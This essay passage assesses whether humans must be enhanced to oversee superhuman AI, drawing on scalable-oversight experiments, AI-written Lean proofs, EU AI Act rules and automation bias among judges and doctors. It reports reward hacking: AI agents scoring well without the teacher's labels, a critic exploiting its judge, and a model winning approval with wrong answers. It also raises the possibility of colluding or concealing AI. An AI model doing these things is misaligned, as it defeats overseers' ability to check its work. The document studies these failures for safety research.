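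Engels and colleagues point out that if oversight is tested repeatedly and one failure is permanent, the chance of keeping control shrinks with each test. With a 99% chance of success at each test, the chance of keeping control falls to a half after 69 tests. With a 57.7% chance of success, it falls below a half after two tests.

### Students that surpass their teachers

An overseer doesn't always have to be more capable than the AI they train. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues introduced an experiment called weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weak model labels examples and a stronger model learns from those labels, including the mistaken ones. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the strong model surpassed its supervisor but did not reach its full capability with simple training methods.

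This can happen because the strong model may already know more than its teacher, so the labels only have to show it which task to do. A poor speller might still make it clear to a good speller that the task is to find spelling mistakes. The danger is that the strong model learns to copy its teacher's mistakes instead.

Researchers measure the result as the "performance gap recovered". A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student could reach 90% with correct labels, a score of 75% on the task would mean the student had recovered half of the gap.

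In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher model with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine AI agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, then worked on the problem for five days at a cost of about $18,000 and recovered 0.97.

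If people could supervise a superintelligence this well, there would be little reason to enhance them. But the methods did not transfer reliably. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the next best recovered 0.75 on mathematics and made the student worse on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, which could easily have been chance. They suspect the problem was how they extracted the model's own judgements.

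A more basic difficulty is that the agents' scores depended on correct labels, which only the researchers had. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see how much of the gap they had recovered. Nobody would have correct labels for decisions that only a superintelligence understands, so nobody could tell a method that recovered 0.97 of the gap from one that recovered 0.23. Some agents also found ways to score well without using the teacher's labels. The researchers were able to notice and disqualify those entries because they still understood what the agents were doing. Anthropic warns that such methods may become much harder to verify as models improve.

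### A better judge or a better helper

Stronger AIs can also help weak overseers. In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested weak models as judges of debates between stronger ones, in subjects including mathematics, coding and logic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes the gains from debate as weak or absent when the judge could see all the information. Debate had done better in earlier studies where the judge had not read the text under discussion. Some of its benefit in those studies may have come from giving the judge facts rather than improving the judge's reasoning.

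Elasky and colleagues then ran an experiment that bears directly on the choice between enhancing overseers and giving them AI tools. One model wrote solutions to 976 programming problems, and a judge had to say whether each was correct. They either replaced a weak judge with a larger model from the same family, or kept the weak judge and showed it a verdict on each solution from a critic, which was that same larger model. The table shows how well the judge recognised both correct and incorrect solutions, with 1 as a perfect score.

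| | Weak judge | Larger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 0.661 | 0.801 |
| Solution and critic's verdict | 0.846 | 0.847 |

Replacing the weak judge with a larger one helped a great deal, but giving the weak judge a critic helped slightly more. With a critic, the larger judge did no better than the weak one. Part of the weak judge's low score came from instructions to be very sceptical. With simpler instructions, it scored 0.746 on its own, but the critic still raised this to 0.847.

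This suggests that a good assistant can substitute for a more able overseer, provided the assistant is honest. The researchers did not ask the critic to mislead anyone. If the critic had colluded with the model that wrote the solutions, a judge that relied on it would have done worse than one that could check solutions without help.

The critic helped in only three of the five pairings of models. In the other two, it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic said instead of checking it. One of these judges did some independent checking in 82% of its sampled correct verdicts when the discussion had no critic, but in only 31% when it had one. People similarly over-rely on an AI's verdict when they see it.

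Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, moved from judging answers to training the model that writes them. In RLAIF, an AI judge supplies the training rewards. Their judge could solve about 67% of a set of mathematics problems, and the model it rewarded had the potential to do better. When trained alone, the model peaked at 72.6% and then got worse as it learned to win the judge's approval with wrong answers. When a critic argued against each answer, the model reached 74.7% and largely stayed there. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so the critic recovered about 45% of the difference between that result and the peak from training alone.

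Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by removing its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fifty words. Letting the model answer the critic nearly made up for this. But debate worked only with a strict word limit on the critic. Without one, the critic, which was supposed to help the judge, soon learned to exploit it and win almost every argument.

Cooperation between the stronger models may work better than rivalry. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a method in which two models that disagree about an expert-level question look for the source of their disagreement, and either can change its answer. Weak judges were then right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after an ordinary debate. The paper also shows mathematically that if the two models usually end up agreeing, the judge's ability hardly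 affects the result. An enhanced judge would then add little. But the method assumes that the models are honest, and neither an enhanced judge nor anyone else would be likely to object if both models agreed on something false.

Several weak overseers may also do what one can't. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, had weaker overseers score each action that a stronger AI proposed. The more the scores differed from those for a safe alternative, such as doing nothing, the larger the penalty on the action. The system then adjusted its caution according to what happened:

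new caution = old caution + η × (loss − α)

Here α is the rate of harm people will accept, η sets the size of the adjustment, and the loss is 1 after a harmful action and 0 after a harmless one. If α is 5%, one harmful action raises caution by as much as nineteen harmless ones lower it. In tests on software tasks, the rate of violations stayed close to the target even though the stronger AI was working against its overseers.

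None of these overseers needs to understand the AI's plans, so the method is evidence against premise 2 for harms that people can survive and recognise. But it is a form of error control, so it doesn't protect against a first mistake that is fatal or that nobody notices.

Adding overseers doesn't help if they all think alike. When Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges, drawn at random from five models, discuss a debate they had read, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. Accuracy fell slightly when all seven judges were copies of one model, and judges in the minority were more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. This is a reason to include people in a group of overseers even if they are not its most capable members.

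### From models to people

Engels and colleagues extrapolated the 400-point gap from models whose general ratings spanned only 274 points. The strongest was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025, far behind the models of late 2026. The slopes may change at higher levels of ability, and a line fitted to old models can't show where. The games were also simple. Each debate topic came from a set of only 20 questions, and models acted against their overseers because the researchers told them to, rather than to pursue aims of their own.

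Models are also imperfect stand-ins for people. Carro and colleagues' debates, which improved people's accuracy, had mixed effects on weaker models. Accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2, but fell from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma 3, a small open model. This may be partly because many of the models could already answer most of the questions. Kenton and colleagues add that their judge and the model it judged had similar designs and training, while a person and a superintelligence might misunderstand each other in different ways. But they also note that companies may well use each generation of models to judge the next, which would make pairs of models the right subjects for experiments. That had apparently not happened by October 2026, when *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods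 in production.

Nobody knows how to convert Elo points into human ability, which is the most serious gap for the argument about enhancement. The 200 points in the worked example could correspond to modest enhancement, radical enhancement or a week's training. None of these studies had people of different ability play the overseer in the games. Doing so would start to show how much people's performance as overseers improves with ability.

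## What experts understand of superhuman chess and AI-written mathematics

A chess computer beat the reigning world champion in 1997, and in 2026 AI proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. These are the closest real cases of a comprehension gap. The players and mathematicians facing it are among the most capable in their fields, so their experience gives some idea of how modestly enhanced overseers would cope.

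### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find out whether people could learn anything from AlphaZero that human players didn't already know. The journal PNAS published the study in 2025.

AlphaZero represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for patterns in those numbers that distinguished between the lines of play it chose and the ones it rejected, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. They then kept a concept only if it was teachable, meaning that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, and new, meaning that it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones.

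Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, and then tried more positions of the same kind. All four improved. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may encode knowledge that humans do not yet have but can understand.

Four people are too few to estimate the size of the effect, and some of the gain may have come from practice with unusual positions. The test for teachability removed any concept that a weaker learner couldn't pick up, so the study shows that people can learn some superhuman knowledge, but it can't show how much is out of their reach. Because every participant was a grandmaster, nobody knows whether a good club player would have learned less.

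Go players seem to have learned from machines as well. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined professional games from 1950 to 2021 and found that players made better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. The programs are still far stronger than any human player.

### Teams of people and chess computers

Garry Kasparov, the champion who lost in 1997, played a match the following year in which both grandmasters could consult a computer. For some years, a person and a computer together were stronger than either alone.

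In 2005, two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online chess tournament open to any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov later attributed the win to their skill in managing the computers, which made up for the grandmasters' better understanding of chess. This counts somewhat against the need for enhancement, since the weaker players won with a better method.

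The writer Kevin Kelly reported that in a similar tournament in 2014, teams won 53 games and programs playing alone won 42. Those totals are hard to interpret without knowing how many games each side played, but they suggest people could still help. Signs of such help are hard to find today. In correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may use any program, nearly all top-level games now end in a draw. The period in which people clearly improved on the computers seems to have lasted less than twenty years.

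With so many draws, neither a human nor a machine can add much. Chess may be close to the third phase that Engels and colleagues describe, in which a player has mastered the game and further ability makes no difference. If so, the end of the human contribution to chess is weaker evidence about tasks that nobody has come close to mastering.

A superhuman program can also have weaknesses that an ordinary player can exploit. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games by slowly surrounding a group of its stones while making distracting moves elsewhere on the board. Another program had found the tactic, but Pelrine could understand it and use it without a computer's help. So an overseer who would lose every normal game might still catch some serious mistakes, especially with an AI assistant that searches for them.

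### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematicians can know that an AI's proof is right without following it, by running a proof checker such as Lean on a formal version that spells out every step down to the basic rules of logic. People used to write formal proofs themselves. Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) gives the example of the Kepler conjecture, about how densely spheres can be packed. Its formal proof took about 20 years of human work and runs to some 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic's AI wrote 13 million lines of formal proof for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician in London who had been working on his own formal proof of that theorem, conceded defeat in *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena.

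The checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is the one people intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), another of Buzzard's posts, illustrates this with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The real theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The faulty version makes the same claim about Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, and is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but would reject any attempted proof. It would be more dangerous to write a statement that was easier than the intended one, because an AI could prove it and the checker would report success.

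The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had made with the company's model Claude. It consisted of 17.4 million lines of Lean, as Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gave four reasons for full confidence in it:

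1. The formal statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and experts had vetted it carefully.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same output.
3. The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem Alpöge had proved with the one in Mathlib.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, and two of them come with formal proofs, based on set theory, that they can never accept a false one.

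The fourth point matters because Lean had a bug earlier in 2026 that could have let a false proof through. The checkers also worked on an inert copy of the proof, so any malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. None of these checks relies on the AI's honesty or track record.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that one independently written checker accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes, much less time than a person would have needed to read it. People had to read only the statements of the hypothesis and a more general version of it, which Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* puts at twenty-odd lines. But each symbol in those lines matters. For example, changing certain "less than" signs to "less than or equal to" in the general version would let in zeros that don't belong and make the statement false.

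Other statements are much harder to read. In October the company Axiom Math released a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional groups on the list. He considered the proof the best evidence that the statement was right, since a list with a mistake would probably have been impossible to prove complete.

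OpenAI released proofs of hundreds of open problems on 6 October, and 290 of them came with Lean code. Buzzard found that in about 38 of those, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. None of the three withdrawn papers had any Lean code.

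### How far mathematicians have understood the proofs

OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that, for many optimisation problems, no fast method can find even a slightly better approximation than the standard one, unless P equals NP. The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that almost none of the new proofs seemed to have been understood by any human yet.

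He quoted messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help. When she asked OpenAI's model what one component was for, it pieced together the answer from claims all over the paper. By the end of the evening she could say that the proof uses a completely new code, a way of representing information, built by a strange recursive construction. She called it "some alien craziness" and still thought there might be a more natural proof.

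Specialists made quicker progress with another result from the same release, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Number theorists had worked through the proof within two weeks, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The proof combines well-known ideas in a surprising way, although mathematicians had long expected that it would need new concepts. Some of its techniques came from the work of Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, who were among those studying it.

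On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP. The result concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of other numbers, and shows that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. A day later, Aaronson (2026) could only outline the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Both seemed to involve a difficult kind of compression followed by diagonalization, one of the oldest techniques in the field. He did not yet know how they got around one of the obstacles to such proofs.

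But Aaronson knew straight away what the result meant. It raised his confidence that P ≠ NP from 95% to 96%. It also answered the question behind a research programme called geometric complexity theory, although neither proof used that programme's methods. Earlier in November, an AI had proved a conjecture that Aaronson posed with Andris Ambainis in 2009. He could also explain what that proof implied for quantum computers, because the two had worked out the implications when they posed the conjecture, as Aaronson (2026) recalls in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*. Experts can use a theorem without understanding its proof, just as the medicines regulator can know what a drug does without knowing why the AI chose the molecule.

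The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the widest gap so far between what AI has proved and what experts understand. Alpöge released it without a paper explaining the argument. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying a few days later, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Alpöge had said that a written version was more than 250,000 pages long. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this a joke, and that the true figure was about 60,000 pages, most of which he suspected were unnecessary.

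In other cases people understood an AI's argument before publishing it. Sanjeev Khanna and two colleagues announced a faster method for finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points, a problem Moshkovitz had also spent about two years on. They wrote that AI had generated all the main ideas, and that they had then carefully verified the argument and simplified it for readers.

### Mistakes in proofs that people understood

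In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that mathematicians should want a proof that people can grasp and share, not just one that passes a checker. In principle, a mathematician can check an ordinary proof without taking anyone's word for it. De Toffoli and Duede admit that such proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes, but say that mathematicians have developed ways of catching errors together, over time and in public.

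Axiom's project tested those methods on the original proof of the classification, which takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which turned the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Most of the problems they found in the published arguments were minor, such as typing errors and missing conditions. But 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy, and the most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification.

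Cook (2026) concludes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues reached the theorem by a different route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. So the experts had accepted a faulty argument for a true conclusion. Their understanding probably helped them recognize that the theorem was true, because people who know a subject well can often tell what is true before anyone has a complete proof, but it was less help in finding the faulty step.

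This is evidence that an overseer who understood a superintelligence's reasoning could not be relied on to find its mistakes. The mathematicians who worked on the classification were honest, and generations of group theorists had the chance to read the proof. An enhanced overseer would be reading much longer arguments, possibly written by an AI to hide something from her.

### Making machine-made proofs readable

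Mathematicians have begun to discuss how to turn proofs like these into something people can learn from. In a lecture quoted by McBurnett, the leading mathematician Terence Tao argued that his profession should care less about who proves a theorem first and more about "proof digestion". By this he meant explaining, reviewing and publishing proofs, and eventually giving each result "its right proof rather than its first proof".

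Part of the work is shortening proofs. Hales mentions a formal proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions that was later pruned from about 500,000 lines to about 200,000. Others have tried to map proofs. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, used software to show which fields of mathematics the proof draws on and how often it moves between them, though he warns that he isn't a mathematician and that the analysis was automatic. Such a map might show a specialist where to start reading, but it does not explain why the argument works.

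In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support translating mathematics into formal code but worry about calls to do it all as quickly as possible. They warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

AI can help with the explaining, as it did for Moshkovitz. But in the experiments with fact-checkers, an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its wrong answers. Mathematicians are better protected, because they can ask for any doubtful claim in an explanation to be written formally and check it in Lean. The explanation might still leave out the most important idea, but they would be hard to persuade of a false theorem.

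### Whether the most gifted understood more

The published accounts don't show that the most able mathematicians understood the new proofs much better than other specialists did, as they should have if the case for enhancement is right. People's progress seems to have depended more on how close a proof was to their own work. Radziwiłł and Dunn recognised techniques they had helped to create. Moshkovitz, who had worked for years on the Unique Games Conjecture, could identify the new construction in an evening. Aaronson, an eminent theorist who works mainly on quantum computing, understood the VP ≠ VNP proof less fully after about the same time.

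Highly able experts also found it hard to foresee what AI could do. Zador recalls that in October 2026, five weeks before the proof, Tao said the Riemann hypothesis was still beyond AI and predicted that people and AIs together might make further progress around 2050.

These are only anecdotes, and nearly everyone in them is already close to the top of the human range. Comparing these people with the general public gives a different impression, since most people could not read even the first page of these proofs. But specialists differ from the public in both talent and training, and the effects of the two can't be separated using these accounts. The accounts also provide almost no evidence about radical enhancement.

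Speed is a better argument for enhancing people. Suppose a mathematician can read 20 pages of a difficult proof a day. A 60,000-page proof would take her more than eight years. If enhancement let her read ten times as fast, she would finish in about ten months, though AI companies would have released many more proofs by then. Shortening the proof could help even more. Landymore reports that another mathematician, who says he had been working on the Riemann hypothesis for over a decade, released his own solution early because of Anthropic's announcement. It is under 1,000 pages long. If it is correct, it is a proof that an unenhanced mathematician could read in about seven weeks at 20 pages a day.

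### When nobody has defined correctness

Chess and mathematics are easier to oversee than most decisions that need oversight, because their results can be tested more clearly. A game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and a proof either follows the rules of logic or doesn't. So mathematicians could accept the Riemann hypothesis as proved within a day, when nobody knew why it was true.

Suppose an AI gave the medicines regulator a Lean proof that its new drug was safe. The proof would have to start from a formal definition of "safe" and a set of assumptions about how human bodies work. Lean could confirm that the conclusion followed from the assumptions, but if one of them was false, the proof would still pass and the drug might still kill people. The regulator would have to judge the definition and the assumptions herself, and they would take up well over twenty lines.

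She could still ask for proofs about the parts of the problem that people can define exactly. For instance, an AI might prove that the software in a drug pump can never deliver more than the maximum dose. Someone would have to check that the formal limit matched the one doctors intended, but after that she wouldn't need to understand how the software worked.

For everything else, the largest part of the overseers' job becomes making sure that a formal statement means what people want it to mean, which mathematicians still had to do in 2026. Enhanced people might well be better at this, because they could keep thousands of lines of definitions in mind at once and notice a loophole before an AI exploited it. But they would still have to ask patients how much nausea is worth an extra year of life, because even a perfect grasp of the definitions would not tell them.

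## How human oversight works in medicine, government and AI companies

Outside mathematics, an overseer rarely has a proof checker. Doctors, judges, police officers and engineers oversee AI systems that outperform them at part of their work, and they sometimes fail. If they fail because they don't understand the systems, that supports premise 2 and the case for enhancement. If they fail because they are rushed, distracted, powerless or badly motivated, more intelligent people in the same jobs might do no better.

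### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that analyse CVs or assess loan applications. Under the current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
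- stay aware of automation bias, the Act's name for over-reliance;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output; and
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

None of this requires an overseer to know why the system reached a particular decision. A bank clerk could satisfy the parts about understanding by knowing that a credit-scoring system is unreliable for recent immigrants, and that a certain score means a one in ten chance of default. This is close to what Sterz and colleagues mean by epistemic access. European law therefore does not require Premise 2 in the sense of understanding reasons. The Act does require overseers to be "natural persons", which would include enhanced humans but not other AIs.

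Facial recognition and other remote biometric systems have a stricter rule. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can exempt the police and border authorities. The second check helps only if the two people make different mistakes. If each accepts half of all false matches and they judge independently, a quarter will get past both, but the second person adds almost nothing if both trust the machine.

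*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that other articles of the Act deal with risk management, data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity, and that oversight is meant for the risks that remain. An inspector can easily confirm that a system has a stop button, but to find out whether the overseers notice the system's mistakes, someone would have to plant some and count how many they catch.

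Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of more than a year (Euronews, 2025). The amended law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. So nobody knows yet how well the article works, and the nearest evidence comes from governments that adopted similar rules earlier.

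### Rules that require a human in the loop

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. He found three approaches:

- Twenty policies restrict decisions that a machine makes "solely" by itself. The best known is the EU's data protection law, the GDPR.
- Fourteen stress that officials are free to disagree with the algorithm. These include documents about the risk scores that American judges see when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial.
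- Seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", without defining the word precisely.

An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone sign them. Green found that even when people are free to disagree with an algorithm, they mostly use that freedom badly. Police officers in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. When judges in several parts of the United States override their algorithms, it is often to detain people whom the algorithm would have released. They have also tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

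A lack of intelligence doesn't explain these failures very well. The London officers needed to know one number, the system's error rate, which their superiors could have told them. The judges were highly educated and had full authority. One likely reason for their caution is that a judge may end up in the newspapers for releasing someone who then commits a crime, but will probably never find out that a person they detained was harmless.

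Judges have also received contradictory instructions. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed them to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence in that case on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that there is no point in using a score that may not change any decision, because it can only improve decisions by changing some of them. Even a very clever overseer could not follow both parts of the court's reasoning.

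The policies that call for meaningful oversight usually state that overseers should understand the algorithm, and suggest using explanations to achieve this. Green cites studies in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more, as they did in the experiments with fact-checkers. In another study, people who could see how a model worked were worse at spotting its errors. These findings are good evidence against relying on explanations, but weaker evidence against the value of understanding, because someone who reads an explanation she can't test hasn't necessarily understood anything.

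Green also cites some encouraging evidence. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm scores reports of child neglect. An evaluation found that staff overrode many of its errors, probably because they had other information about the families.

### Why the task is hard, and Green's remedy

One of Green's arguments supports the case for enhancement. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" in 1983. Green adds that judging a prediction is harder than making one, which seems to contradict the theory that checking an answer is easier than finding it. But that theory applies to answers like the factors of a large number, which anyone can check by multiplying them, and a risk score comes with no evidence that a judge could check.

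A single outcome can't show whether a risk score is accurate. If an algorithm gives a defendant a 30% chance of reoffending, it may be right whether he reoffends or not. But a clerk can look up 1,000 defendants with the same score and count whether roughly 300 of them reoffended. This check only requires counting, yet it lets the court system detect a fault that no judge could see in any one case.

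Green's remedy works at this level. He calls it institutional oversight, and it has two stages:

1. Before an agency uses an algorithm, it publishes a report arguing that the algorithm is suitable for the decision. If the plan relies on human overseers, the report has to include evidence that they can do the job, ideally from experiments with laypeople and then with the officials themselves.
2. The public or an elected body reviews the report, and the agency can't use the algorithm without its approval. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does something similar for surveillance technology, which city departments may not use until the city council agrees.

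Green would prohibit some uses of algorithms, however accurate the algorithm was. For the rest, the role of people would depend on how much discretion a decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. People should decide alone when the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. A trustworthy algorithm can work mostly by itself on decisions that need little discretion. In mixed cases people should decide, using the algorithm only where research shows that it improves their decisions.

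Green wants governments to assume that human oversight doesn't work until somebody shows that it does. Under the same rule, somebody would have to show that oversight by enhanced humans works, and their high scores on an intelligence test would not be enough.

His remedy depends on past results and on the agency being able to stop using the algorithm, so with a superintelligence it would have the same limits as any track record. His evidence also comes mainly from simple scoring tools, which, unlike chatbots, can't answer questions.

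### Automation bias among doctors

Doctors provide a better test than police officers of whether ability protects an overseer from an AI's mistakes, because they have years of training in the task the AI performs. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, all groups rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists rated 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%. Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced radiologists misrated more than half of these images, most of which they could probably have rated correctly without help.

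These were test images, but hospitals have had trouble with real patients too. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan examined a widely used program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It raised alerts for 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Clinicians who get that many false alarms have good reason to ignore them, and those who rely on the program will overlook the patients it misses. The research team was a more useful overseer than the clinicians because it compared thousands of alerts with what happened afterwards.

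Working with AI may also make doctors worse at working without it. A 2025 study of four Polish clinics covered colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of these patients before the clinics introduced AI for other examinations, and in 22% afterwards. This was not a controlled trial, so something else may have caused the drop. But if the cause was lack of practice, more intelligence would not obviously prevent such a decline.

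### What a less accurate doctor can check

The gap between doctors and AI is now much wider than in those studies. In October 2026 *Science* published Microsoft's tests of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses simulated patients. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes how the system chooses which questions to ask and which tests to order, and revises its diagnosis as results arrive. The table shows the share of correct diagnoses, from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

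| | MAI-DxO | Physicians with textbooks and internet | Physicians without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. Microsoft compared it with individual generalists rather than teams of specialists, and the simulations can't show whether real patients would have recovered.

A physician who is right 36% of the time should not overrule an AI that is right 83% of the time just because she disagrees with it. If the two worked through 100 hard cases separately and their mistakes were unrelated, on average only the AI would be right in about 53 cases and only the physician in about 6.

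| | Physician right | Physician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 30 | 53 |
| AI wrong | 6 | 11 |

If she replaced the AI's diagnosis with her own whenever they differed, she would correct 6 mistakes and make 53 new ones. But she could use her own diagnoses to decide which cases need more attention. Two people who independently reach the same rare diagnosis are unlikely both to be wrong, so she could accept the 30 or so cases on which she and the AI agree and spend her time on the other 70. In practice, the same misleading symptoms would sometimes fool both of them, so agreement would be weaker evidence than it is in this example. She would also have to write down her diagnosis before seeing the AI's, which Green lists among the few measures that have improved how people work with algorithms.

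For the remaining cases, she needs something other than her own diagnosis to check against. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes a patient from the study who had weak legs and bleeding gums, kept falling, bruised easily and was losing teeth. GPT-5, an ordinary AI model, ordered several tests for nerve disorders and ended with a vague explanation. MAI-DxO identified scurvy as a possible cause because the patient had once had a gastric bypass and ate little fruit, and it ordered a vitamin C test that confirmed the diagnosis. A physician can check the diagnosis against that test result even if she would never have thought of scurvy herself.

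She can also look for facts the diagnosis doesn't explain. One of the five roles within MAI-DxO does this by arguing against whatever diagnosis the others favour. A nerve disorder might explain weak legs but not bleeding gums, and a doctor can notice that without knowing the right diagnosis.

The AI's information may be wrong too. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), about a different study, describes a patient with a blood clot in the lungs who was getting worse. The medical team thought the medication had failed, but the AI found lupus in the patient's records and flagged a complication of it as a possible cause. The team could have checked whether the records mentioned lupus.

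Finally, a physician can ask what would happen if the AI were wrong. Vitamin C is cheap and almost harmless, so she could prescribe it on fairly weak evidence and see whether the patient improved. She should ask for much stronger evidence before recommending an operation.

All these checks depend on there eventually being an answer that people can recognise as right. The hard cases in Microsoft's study came from a medical journal, which could publish them because someone had eventually established the diagnosis. The study therefore leaves out illnesses that nobody has diagnosed, where a physician would find an AI's answer hardest to check.

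### Supervising AI inside AI companies

AI companies come closest to the situation described in the argument for enhanced overseers, because their staff work with the most capable systems. AI now writes most of the leading companies' code. Engineers usually check it by running automated tests, having other AIs review it and reading selected parts themselves.

Human overseers can't read everything an AI produces. If an AI agent writes 20,000 lines of code a day and an engineer can carefully review 300 lines an hour, she would need about 67 hours to review one day's output. As with long proofs, an enhancement that let her read faster would help only until the AI produced more.

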